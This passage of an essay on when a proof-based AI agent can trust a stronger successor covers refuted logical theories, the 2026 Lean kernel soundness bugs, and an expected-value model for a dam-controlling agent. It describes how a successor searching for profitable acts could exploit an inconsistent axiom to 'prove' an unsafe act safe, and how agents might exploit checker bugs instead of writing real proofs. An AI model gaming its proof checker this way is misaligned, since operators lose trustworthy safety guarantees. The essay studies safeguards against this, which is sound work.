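1. There are 1,000,001 numbers from 0 to 1,000,000. The proof therefore leaves out at least one of them, m.
2. Read "x is feasible" as "x is at most m".
3. On this reading 0 is feasible and θ is not. The second axiom fails only when x is m, and the proof never applies it to m.
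4. Every axiom the proof uses is now a theorem of PA. If the conclusion does not contain the word "feasible", PA therefore proves it.

A proof can also use the second axiom in general reasoning, which makes a trillion far too small. Call a number a stride if adding it to any feasible number gives a feasible number. By the second axiom, 1 is a stride, and the sum of two strides is a stride. So 2, 4, 8 and so on are strides, and fewer than 80 additions show that a trillion is one. Since 0 is feasible, a trillion is feasible, which contradicts the third axiom.

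One can replace general reasoning of this kind with applications to particular numbers. This may make the proof enormously longer, but its new length is at most roughly a tower of exponentials as high as the original proof is long. Parikh's theorem follows if θ is larger than this bound. For example, if θ is a tower 2^(2^(2^…)) of a billion 2s, then any statement of ordinary arithmetic that the theory proves in at most a million symbols is a theorem of PA, even though the theory also proves 0 = 1 with a longer proof.

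A parent could in principle use such a theory safely by limiting the length of the successor's proofs. This requires a known safe limit, and Parikh could calculate one only because he had chosen θ himself. A newly proposed axiom usually gives no basis for such a calculation, and a guessed limit may be too high. A limit of a million symbols, for example, would have allowed Russell's seven-line argument against Basic Law V.

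## How long contradictions have stayed hidden

Set theorists count decades of work without a contradiction as evidence for large cardinals, and people often defend ZF in the same way. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how long contradictions usually take to find, and theories that turned out to be inconsistent provide some data on this.

### The record

Most of the dates below come from Zach's list and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic*. The latest refutation comes from Koellner's *On Reflection Principles* (2008). For theories that nobody has refuted, the last column gives their age in 2026.

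| Proposal | Year | Refuted | Finder | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's Basic Law V | 1893 | 1902 | Russell | 9 |
| Frege's amended law, V′ | 1903 | 1938 | Leśniewski | 35 |
| Russell's substitutional theory | 1905 | by 1907 | Russell | 1–2 |
| Church's logic | 1932 | 1934 | Kleene and Rosser | 2 |
| Curry's logic with equality axioms | 1934 | by 1935 | Kleene and Rosser | 0–1 |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | 1941 | Rosser, Lyndon | 1 |
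| Da Costa's paraconsistent set theories | 1960s | 1985 | Arruda | 16–25 |
| Kreisel and Goodman's theory of constructions | 1960s | 1968 | Goodman | up to 8 |
| Reinhardt's axiom, with choice | 1967 | by 1971 | Kunen | up to 4 |
| Martin-Löf's type of all types | 1971 | 1972 | Girard | 1 |
| System U⁻, "maybe consistent" | 1972 | 1991 | Coquand | 19 |
| Tait's higher-order reflection | 2005 | 2007 | Koellner | 2 |
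| Peano's axioms for arithmetic | 1889 | no | | 137 |
| Zermelo's set theory | 1908 | no | | 118 |
| ZF, which adds replacement | 1922 | no | | 104 |
| New Foundations | 1937 | no | | 89 |

Russell and Goodman refuted their own theories. Russell's substitutional theory replaced classes with the substitution of one thing for another in a proposition, so it had to treat propositions as objects. He had already seen in 1903 how this could lead to a contradiction. For every class of propositions, there is a proposition that all its members are true. Russell held that different classes give different propositions, so there would be a separate proposition for every class of propositions, which contradicts Cantor's theorem.

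Georg Kreisel and Nicolas Goodman wanted a formal theory of what counts as a constructive proof. The inconsistent version allowed self-reference and assumed that whatever has a proof is true. The theory S, whose soundness axioms were about S itself, failed for much the same reason.

William Tait's reflection principles are different from the soundness schema of the same name. Under these principles, whatever is true of V is already true of some stage V(α). Applied to statements about sets and classes of sets, this yields inaccessible cardinals and more. But Reinhardt noted in 1974 that it fails if the statements may also mention a collection of classes. Let A be the collection of all classes of the form "the ordinals below β". Every class in A has an upper bound in V. At any stage V(α), however, only the part of each class that lies in V(α) remains, and one of the classes then contains every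 ordinal of that stage, so it has no upper bound there.

Tait responded by excluding statements which deny that a class belongs to a collection, or that two classes are identical. In his 2003 dissertation, Koellner proved that the weaker of the remaining principles, in which "for every" ranges over nothing higher than classes of sets, are consistent if a fairly modest large cardinal exists. Tait suggested in 2005 that the proof would extend to the others, but in 2007 Koellner derived a contradiction from the very next principle. The refutation used the same initial segments of the ordinals as Reinhardt's example, and one of its ingredients had been in print for 33 years.

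### Church's and Curry's logics

In the early 1930s Alonzo Church and Haskell Curry each proposed a logic without types, in which any expression could be applied to any other, including itself. Church's basic device was abstraction, which uses the term λx.M to name the function that takes x to M, so λx.(x + 1) adds one. His system had rules for computing with such terms and for asserting some of them as true, as well as constants for "and", "not", "there is" and a restricted form of "if … then".

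Russell's predicate is easy to write in this language. Let R be λx.not(xx), where xx is x applied to itself. Then RR computes to not(RR). Church hoped to avoid contradictions by allowing a function to be undefined for some arguments, so that RR need not be true or false.

Curry eliminated variables by building all expressions from a few operators called combinators, such as W, which duplicates an argument (Wxy = xyy), and C, which swaps two (Cxyz = xzy). He blamed the paradoxes on the assumption that every combination of concepts is a proposition, and wanted the theory to determine which combinations are. According to Zach, only the equality axioms that Curry proposed in 1934 lead to a contradiction.

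Church's own work prompted the refutation. In 1934 he used a paradox that Jules Richard had published in 1905 to prove a kind of incompleteness theorem. Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser then used the same paradox to prove both systems inconsistent, and published the result in 1935.

1. List the functions on natural numbers that the system can define and can prove to have a value for every number. Call them f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on.
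2. The system can define this list, and can prove that every function on it has a value for every number.
3. Let g(n) be fₙ(n) + 1. By line 2, the system can define g and prove that it always has a value.
4. So g is on the list, as fₖ for some k.
5. Then fₖ(k) = g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible.

PA can also define such a list, but if PA is consistent, it can't prove line 2, because that would amount to proving part of its own soundness. Church's and Curry's systems were strong enough to prove line 2.

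In 1941 Curry traced the inconsistency to two properties of both systems. Whenever they derive B from the assumption A, they also prove "if A, then B". And for every expression that contains a variable x, they have a term for the corresponding function of x. Each property is convenient and looks harmless, but no consistent system of this kind has both. His proof still relied on coding terms as numbers. He soon found that the coding was unnecessary, and in 1942 he published the argument now called Curry's paradox.

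Let B be any statement, and let H be λy.(yy → B), where the arrow means "if … then". Let A be HH. Computing HH gives HH → B, so A equals A → B.

1. A → A.
2. A → (A → B). (Replace the second A in line 1 by its equal.)
3. A → B. (An assumption made twice is no stronger than the same assumption made once.)
4. A. (This is equal to line 3.)
5. B. (From lines 3 and 4.)

Negation appears nowhere, so weakening its laws does not help. The proof of Löb's theorem has a similar structure, with "if S proves L, then A" in place of A → B.

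Several changes block the argument. Church removed the logical rules and kept the computational ones, which form the lambda calculus, a consistent theory of functions. Curry suggested deciding within the system which terms are propositions, which leads to a hierarchy of levels. Frederic Fitch pointed out in 1936 that Russell's paradox depends on the duplicating combinator W. This combinator corresponds to contraction, the rule used in line 3, which most people would never think to question. In 1981 Grišin proved that unrestricted comprehension, the principle behind Russell's paradox, is consistent in a logic without contraction.

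A short contradiction can take a long time to find. Curry completed a system in 1934 but did not publish his five-line refutation of it until 1942. The first refutation was long and indirect, going through arithmetic.

### What the table can support

The median delay among the refuted proposals is two years, excluding V′, da Costa's set theories and System U⁻. Each of those three took at least sixteen years to refute. V′ was a hurried repair to a system Frege never completed, and the consistency of U⁻ was an open question in a dissertation. Theories by Quine or Church had careful readers from the start, so the short median partly reflects how much attention famous logicians receive.

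The table also contains only contradictions that someone has found. A theory from 1950 with a contradiction that nobody will find until 2100 is not among the failures, and may even be among the survivors, so the recorded delays are too short on average. The table cannot be used to estimate how often new theories fail, because Zach set out to list famous failures and there is no matching list of proposals that turned out well.

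Applying the record to a new axiom also requires deciding which past proposals it resembles. Frege, Quine and Martin-Löf all admitted new objects by a very general rule, and their systems were found inconsistent within nine years. A successor that adds one more inaccessible cardinal resembles the large cardinal axioms below Kunen's bound, none of which anyone has refuted. Some cases are hard to classify or date. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann misstated the substitution rules in successive editions of their logic textbook, which made the system unsound but, as far as Zach knows, not inconsistent. Tait's contradiction stayed hidden for two years if counted from his 2005 essay, or seventeen if counted from his first paper on such principles.

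Years are also a poor measure of how hard people have searched. Quine's system lasted about a year, but Rosser refuted it within about a month of voicing his doubts. V′ survived for 35 years largely because few people examined it.

AI has made the comparison between years even less reliable, because it can put a theory to a lot of use in a short time. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that AI generated the 13 million lines of Lean in Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But, as with Basic Law V, a long proof tests only the axioms it needs.

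### A survival estimate

Suppose that all one knows about a theory is that it has lasted t years. Assume that someone will refute it eventually, and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere between its proposal and its refutation. The refutation comes within the next s years exactly when more than t/(t + s) of the theory's lifetime has already passed. The chance of this is

s/(t + s).

For a two-year-old theory, the chance of a refutation in the next ten years is 10/12, or 83%. For Zermelo's set theory, which has lasted 118 years, it is 10/128, or about 8%. Older theories deserve more confidence, but these numbers are only an illustration.

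The main defect is the assumption that every theory will be refuted. We could instead assume that each theory has an even chance of being consistent at the outset, and that an inconsistent theory survives t years with probability 2/(t + 2), so half of inconsistent theories are refuted within two years. The chance of a refutation in the next ten years then falls to 24% for the new theory and about 0.1% for Zermelo's. These assumptions are also rough guesses, but they lower the second figure by a factor of about sixty.

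On the same assumptions, the new theory has a 1 in 3 chance of being inconsistent, and Zermelo's has a 1 in 61 chance. These figures matter more to the parent than the chance of a published refutation, because its successor might find a contradiction that no logician has found.

The formula also ignores the theory's content. If someone first wrote down PA + Con(PA) yesterday, the formula would give it a 99.97% chance of refutation within ten years, although anyone who believes that PA is sound has good reason to expect no refutation at all. The result also depends on whether s and t measure years or effort. If they measure effort, and AI systems search as hard in the next year as all logicians have since 1908, then s equals t and the formula gives Zermelo's theory a one-half chance of refutation in that year.

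### Lean's soundness bugs of 2026

AI systems are already good at finding proofs of contradictions in Lean, although the known cases all exploit programming errors. False is Lean's standard empty type, so a proof of False is a contradiction. On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that allowed such a proof. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

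Three days later Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False. De Moura recounts that the developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

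The bug was in the Lean kernel's code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of constructing its members, and it is nested if a constructor uses the type inside another type, as when a tree contains a list of trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler auxiliary one. If a parameter did not occur in any constructor's fields, the translation removed it before the kernel had checked it, so an ill-typed term there could go undetected. Lean's usual interface would have caught the term, but a program can send definitions directly to the kernel.

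Nanoda did check that parameter, but the old version had an unrelated bug, which the hidden term also exploited. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. In August, Lean's developers fixed three more ways to prove False that Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, explains them.

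- The kernel remembered which terms it had found equal and combined these results. Since its equality test misses some true equalities, its answers came to depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this, and nanoda caught both.
- When the kernel could not determine whether a term was a proposition, it treated the term as not being one, instead of rejecting it. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well.
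- A 32-bit counter used to manage memory could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The resulting corruption could lead to a proof of False. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

In September the security firm Trail of Bits found an error outside Lean's kernel while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a fault in a function that extracts part of a string made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof.

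None of these errors belongs in the table, because they were bugs in programs that accepted proofs Lean's rules forbid. The developers could fix them by correcting the code, without giving up any axiom. If the rules themselves were contradictory, even a perfect kernel would accept a proof of False. The consistency proof for con-leche shows that such a contradiction would also mean that set theory with inaccessible cardinals is inconsistent.

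De Moura therefore calls the Collatz bug "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory." He also argues that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date, since fooling both took two distinct bugs. Openwall (2026) reports that he said of the attacks, "This is going to keep happening."

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames the design of Lean's kernel. He objects that it takes nested inductive types as basic. In set theory or simple type theory, one can construct recursive types and functions from a few axioms. This is laborious, but the constructions stay outside the kernel, so a mistake in them cannot produce a contradiction. Borrowing from Russell, he compares postulating what one wants to theft and constructing it to honest toil. He acknowledges that Isabelle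 has had soundness bugs too, but says it has had far fewer than certain other systems.

He also doubted the value of independent checkers, writing on July 30 that he knew of no case where one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Independent checkers have since caught several such errors, so the evidence on this point now favours de Moura. But nanoda's failure on the second August bug shows that two kernels can share a mistake. Paulson's argument for a small kernel is unaffected, and it applies to axioms as well as code, because each basic rule is another thing the designers may have got wrong.

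No one found a contradiction in Lean's rules during these months. This is fairly weak evidence that the rules are consistent, because much of the search targeted the code, where mistakes are probably easier to find. An AI search for a contradiction from a successor's new axiom would be more informative if it worked from the axiom itself and used several correct kernels to discard proofs that depend on bugs.

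## Deciding whether to accept a stronger successor

Suppose the parent at the dam reasons in ZFC and its designers offer it three successors. The Con successor reasons in ZFC + Con(ZFC). The measurable successor reasons in ZFC plus the axiom that a measurable cardinal exists. The Reinhardt successor drops the axiom of choice and reasons in ZF plus the axiom that a Reinhardt cardinal exists. All three keep the parent's rule of acting only on a proof that the act is safe. Löb's theorem prevents the parent from proving any of them sound, so it has to use the five questions.

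### Where the answers diverge

The Con successor adds Con(ZFC), which makes explicit a trust in ZFC that the parent already has. The parent therefore only has to check that the axiom lists ZFC's axioms plainly and is about ZFC, not the enlarged theory. The other two successors assume new objects, which trust in ZFC does not justify. The Reinhardt successor also rejects one of the parent's axioms. It and the parent can still share theorems about natural numbers, but their combined theorems about sets are inconsistent by Kunen's theorem, even if each agent's own theory is consistent.

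Kunen's contradiction is also the known one to try on both new objects, the measurable cardinal and the Reinhardt cardinal. The embedding for a measurable cardinal takes V into a smaller class M, and the proof stops at line 7 because M does not contain the set J. For a Reinhardt cardinal, the proof lacks only the function f, which Kunen built with the axiom of choice. The measurable successor must also avoid the axiom that every set is constructible, which Dana Scott proved in 1961 contradicts the existence of a measurable cardinal. ZFC does not include that axiom, but the parent should check that nobody has added it to the successor.

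ZFC cannot prove any of the three theories consistent, since each of them proves Con(ZFC). The three form a ladder under Osinski's definition, by which one theory is stronger than another if it proves the other consistent. ZF with a Reinhardt cardinal proves that ZFC with a measurable cardinal is consistent, which in turn proves that ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent. If a theory on the ladder were inconsistent, the one above could verify the contradiction while also proving that there is none, so it would be inconsistent too. The probability of inconsistency that the parent assigns must therefore not fall as it goes up the ladder.

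The theories also differ in what one must assume to prove them consistent. One strongly inaccessible cardinal is enough for ZFC + Con(ZFC). For ZFC with a measurable cardinal, one can assume a Woodin cardinal, which is stronger, or start from an equivalent assumption. Robert Solovay proved that ZFC with a measurable cardinal is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent with a measure that extends ordinary length to every set of real numbers. Nobody has derived the consistency of a Reinhardt cardinal from any axiom compatible with choice.

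The record of attempted refutations supports the same conclusion. Stanisław Ulam introduced measurable cardinals in 1930, and specialists have used them and tried to refute them for decades. Reinhardt cardinals have had less use, and McCallum's announced refutation is still unconfirmed. According to McCallum, *Large cardinals beyond choice* describes two possible futures for set theory. In one, mathematicians confirm conjectures that imply these cardinals are inconsistent, and in the other they gain confidence in the cardinals. An operator who is not a set theorist has no basis for ruling out either future.

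Only the cost of an error is the same for all three successors, because they would control the same gates.

### The expected value of accepting

Let p be the chance that the successor's theory is inconsistent. Let q be the chance that, if it is, the successor reaches a contradiction and acts on it before anyone notices. Let G be the gain from a successor that works, and L the loss from a disaster. If refusing is worth 0, accepting is worth

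(1 − pq)G − pqL,

which is positive exactly when pq is less than G/(G + L).

The numbers in this example are invented. A better control program is worth G = 1 over the successor's working life, and a flood does L = 10,000 in damage, so pq has to stay below about 1 in 10,000.

| Successor | p | Value if q = 1 | Value if q = 0.1 | Value if q = 0.01 | Accept if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
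| Con | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Measurable | 0.002 | −19 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Reinhardt | 0.5 | −5,000 | −499 | −49 | 0.0002 |

On these numbers, the exact value of p does not matter for the Reinhardt successor. With q at 0.1, p would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.001 before accepting made sense, and a parent that takes McCallum's preprint at all seriously will not set p that low. For the measurable successor, the decision depends on q, which the designers can influence. The ratio of L to G matters as much as either probability, so an axiom that would be a terrible basis for running a dam can still be a reasonable research topic. For a set theorist who would lose only some years of work, L might be 10, and exploring Reinhardt cardinals with q at 0.1 is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

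The formula treats the parent as free of risk, which is wrong. The earlier survival estimate gave Zermelo's set theory a 1 in 61 chance of being inconsistent. With p that high, the formula tells the parent to refuse even the Con successor unless q is below about 0.006. But ZFC includes Zermelo's axioms, so the parent already runs a similar risk. If p₀ and q₀ are the parent's own values, it should accept when

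(1 − pq)G > (pq − p₀q₀)L.

For the Con successor, p is very close to p₀, so most of the extra risk comes from a difference between q and q₀. For the other two successors, the new axiom also increases p.

The parent should also compare the successors. Suppose the measurable successor would gain 1.05 where the Con successor gains 1. With q at 0.01, the measurable successor is worth about 0.85 and the Con successor 0.99. The parent should therefore choose the Con successor, though either is better than refusing. It is hard to think of a control program whose safety proof needs a measurable cardinal, so the extra gain at a dam is probably small.

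A successor may build successors of its own. If a thousand generations all use the same new axiom, they share a single risk, which never exceeds p however large q becomes. But if each generation adds a new axiom with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being contradictory, the chance that at least one is contradictory is almost 10%. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* aimed to avoid this accumulating risk by using proofs, which works only if the axioms are true.

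### Why searching for favoured acts raises q

Suppose the successor ranks possible acts by profit, tries to prove the best one safe, and moves down the list when it runs out of time. At a dam, safety limits often keep the operator from making more profit. For example, keeping the reservoir full until a storm arrives generates more power. The acts at the top of the list are therefore unsafe more often than acts in general, and when the successor tries to prove an unsafe act safe, it is in effect searching for a flaw in its axioms.

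If each of the successor's searches for a proof that an act is safe has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a contradiction, then a thousand searches have a 63% chance of reaching at least one. A mathematician who uses the same axiom to prove ordinary theorems could work for years without running such a search, and would see that something was wrong if they derived both A and not-A. The successor may not notice, because its proof ends with "this act is safe", the conclusion it was looking for.

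Breitner describes a similar worry about proof checkers, that AI agents might exploit a bug in Lean to avoid writing a real proof. He calls the worry theoretical because he has not seen an agent do this unless explicitly asked. This is mildly reassuring about agents trying to prove a true theorem, since they can succeed honestly. It is less reassuring about a search for a proof that an unsafe act is safe, because no honest proof exists. Such a search can also go wrong without any intention to cheat, since it returns the first valid proof it reaches.

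The parent cannot calculate q by listing the acts in advance. Demski and colleagues discuss Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for a trustor that cannot predict the trustee's acts. The parent can still lower q by letting the successor search only for proofs about a short list of acts that engineers already consider reasonable, since far fewer searches will then be for proofs of falsehoods.

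### Turing and Wittgenstein on falling bridges

In 1939 Alan Turing attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, where they argued about whether a hidden contradiction can do harm. Wittgenstein considered the Liar paradox a useless language game and asked where the harm would come from. *Wittgenstein Vs Turing* (2013) reproduces Turing's answer that harm requires an application, in which "a bridge may fall down or something of that sort". He thought nobody could apply a calculus with confidence until they knew it had no hidden contradictions.

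*Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson 2020) reconstructs Turing's and Wittgenstein's positions. Turing imagined clerks who use a logical system to design a bridge. The bridge falls, and someone finds a contradiction in the system only afterwards. He also gave the example of someone who had learned to multiply in Frege's symbolism and could use Russell's paradox to get a wrong product. Wittgenstein replied that a bridge falls either because the engineers have a natural law wrong or because someone has miscalculated, and he did not accept that the calculus itself could be a third cause. Charles Chihara later defended Turing's side, arguing that the engineers might follow every rule correctly and still reach a false result because the rules are unsound. They would find nothing wrong if they rechecked their data and their physics.

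Matthíasson's defence of Wittgenstein starts from Wittgenstein's advice to draw no conclusions from a contradiction. Engineers who take this advice have adopted a paraconsistent logic. Under its rules, deriving an arbitrary statement from a contradiction is an ordinary miscalculation, which a careful recheck will find. If their calculus instead proves both that force equals mass times acceleration and that it does not, the danger comes from the second statement, because it is false. A consistent calculus that proved only the false statement would be just as dangerous. If somebody found a contradiction in arithmetic tomorrow, people would go on counting and weighing, and would not conclude that all their past results were wrong.

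Wittgenstein was right that users need true results and that consistency does not guarantee them. But his defence works only for people who have already changed their logic. The three successors use classical logic, in which explosion is valid, so it would pass a recheck. Turing also objected that banning explosion is not enough, because any statement can still be derived in other ways. Defenders of Wittgenstein reply that some paraconsistent logics prevent this. Curry's paradox, published three years after Turing's objection, shows that such a logic may also have to give up contraction.

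The two men disagree mainly about how likely a contradiction is to cause trouble. Wittgenstein said it was no more likely to do so than anything else. This is plausible for clerks who calculate the load on a beam, since their calculations don't tend to end in a contradiction, but it is false for an agent that searches for a proof of whatever it wants to do. A wrong coefficient leads to errors of a particular kind, whereas the agent can use a contradiction to prove whichever falsehood would be most useful to it.

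### Claims the parent can recheck

How much the parent has to trust a successor depends on what the successor proves. Suppose the successor's theory contains elementary arithmetic and proves that a control program never reaches a dangerous state. If that claim is false, the program reaches such a state after finitely many steps. The theory can then prove that the program reaches it, so the theory is inconsistent. Therefore, if the theory is consistent, every claim of this form that it proves is true, even if it proves false claims of other kinds.

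However, a consistent theory can prove that something will eventually happen when it never will, as the gate example showed. Designers can avoid this problem by requiring a deadline, because they can check a claim such as "The gate closes within 60 seconds" by running the model for 60 seconds.

The successor can often hand over something that lets the parent verify a claim in ZFC or a much weaker theory.

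| Claim | What the successor supplies | What the parent does |
|---|---|---|
| Some gate setting keeps the water below the limit for 72 hours in the model | The setting | Runs the model once |
| A control program never reaches a dangerous state | An invariant | Checks three conditions |
| A program stops on every input | A quantity that falls at every step | Checks that it falls and cannot fall forever |
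| ZFC is consistent | A proof from the new axiom | Cannot recheck it in ZFC |

An invariant is a condition that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that no dangerous state satisfies. Finding one can take great ingenuity, but checking these three properties is often routine. To prove that a program stops, one can use a quantity that falls at every step. This can be a natural number, which cannot fall forever. If it is an ordinal, as in the proof of Goodstein's theorem, the parent also needs a theory that proves there is no endless descent from that ordinal.

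In the first three rows, the new axiom guides the search but does not appear in the final argument. The parent could even use the Reinhardt successor this way. If the successor's theory is inconsistent, the successor will propose settings and invariants that fail the checks, which wastes time but does not open any gates.

### Safeguards and their costs

The best safeguard available is to let the strong theory find claims and the weak theory check them. The parent still benefits from a better search, but it loses every theorem that cannot be proved without the new axiom, and every theorem whose proof in the weak theory is too long to write out. Checking can take little effort. De Moura describes a single Lean command, with the option "paranoid", that rechecks a project with four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory is corrupted. This protects against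 faulty checkers but not against faulty axioms.

Labelling each conclusion with the axioms it uses takes almost no effort, because a proof assistant can compute the labels. The parent can then act freely on theorems of ZFC and require a human decision for other conclusions. If someone later refutes the new axiom, the operators know which conclusions to withdraw. Labels would have helped Frege, whose only essential use of Basic Law V was to derive Hume's Principle.

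In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny shows that this label can mislead, using seven small Lean files that all build without errors. Five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another calls 1 a prime number. Lean's command for listing axioms exposes two of the files, which use a hidden axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof. Three others rely on misleading definitions, and every kernel accepts them, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem. Xena advises testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and notes that in many cases, including OpenAI's October release, nobody has done so systematically.

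A limit on proof length is a weaker safeguard because, unlike in Parikh's example, we seldom know what limit is safe for a new axiom. A low limit also excludes legitimate proofs, some of which run to millions of lines. Limiting total search time is more useful because it lowers q directly, though it means missing some safe and profitable acts.

The designers can also use the successor's own proof search to test it for inconsistency. Before the successor controls anything, they give it "0 = 1" as a goal and let it search for at least as long as it will ever search for a safety proof. If its theory is inconsistent, a proof of "0 = 1" exists, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. A failed search lowers q, though not to zero, because a later search about gates and rivers may lead to different lemmas and reach a contradiction that the test missed. The test takes computing time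 and will not detect a theory that is consistent but unsound.

A fallback is a weaker theory, with control programs already verified in it, to which the operators can return if a contradiction appears. Maintaining a fallback means keeping both systems working. ZFC is the natural fallback for the measurable and Reinhardt successors. The Con successor should have a weaker fallback, such as PA, because a contradiction there would show that ZFC proves a falsehood. In every case the fallback protects only decisions made after the contradiction is found, and the gates may already be open by then.

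With these safeguards, and with p and L anywhere near the invented values, the three successors should get different powers. The Con successor can act on its own proofs that a program never reaches a dangerous state. The measurable successor should submit its claims for rechecking in ZFC, label any that fail the recheck, and send them to the operators. The Reinhardt successor should only suggest settings and invariants.

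### Logical induction

All this requires a value for p, but ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would then have to be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

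"Logical Induction" proposes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process lists the theorems of a base theory such as PA or ZFC. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can earn unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computable logical inductor exists, and that every logical inductor has the following properties.

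1. Take any consistent theory S whose axioms a machine can list, even one much stronger than the base theory, and any computable function f. The probability on day n that S has no proof of a contradiction of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows.
2. Take any sequence of inconsistent theories S₁, S₂, S₃, … that a computer can write out efficiently. The probability on day n that Sₙ is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows.

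A reasoner could satisfy the result about consistent theories just by trusting every theory until someone refuted it, but it would then trust some inconsistent theories for a very long time. For large enough n, a logical inductor distrusts the inconsistent theory Sₙ by day n, even if the shortest contradiction in Sₙ is far too long to find by then. If its price on day n for "Sₙ is inconsistent" were below 90 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could keep buying shares in that claim, each of which eventually pays a dollar, and make unlimited profits.

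A logical inductor helps most when a proposed axiom belongs to a recognisable family. If it had processed many principles that failed in the way Basic Law V did, it could assign a low probability to the next one's consistency before anyone refuted it. For a single unfamiliar axiom, the theorem guarantees only that the inductor will eventually assign a low probability to the theory's consistency if the theory is inconsistent.

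However, the probability that a theory has no contradiction of *any* length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 if the base theory neither proves nor refutes the theory's consistency. A logical inductor based on ZFC would therefore never become certain that ZFC with a measurable cardinal is consistent, even if it is. So p should be the probability of a contradiction short enough for the successor to reach, which can approach 0 for a good axiom.

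A logical inductor can also reason from an axiom without accepting it. Its probabilities conditional on the existence of a measurable cardinal form a logical inductor for the theory with that axiom, so the parent can use a graded version of labelling. Logical inductors also have a property called self-trust. Roughly, an inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability being at least 0.9, is at least about 0.9. This property does not automatically extend to the probabilities of a successor with a new axiom.

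None of these theorems gives the number of days the parent has to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their convergence bounds as poor and the algorithm as impractical, and note that it does not make decisions. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so on the day the parent has to decide, it could be certain that Basic Law V is consistent.
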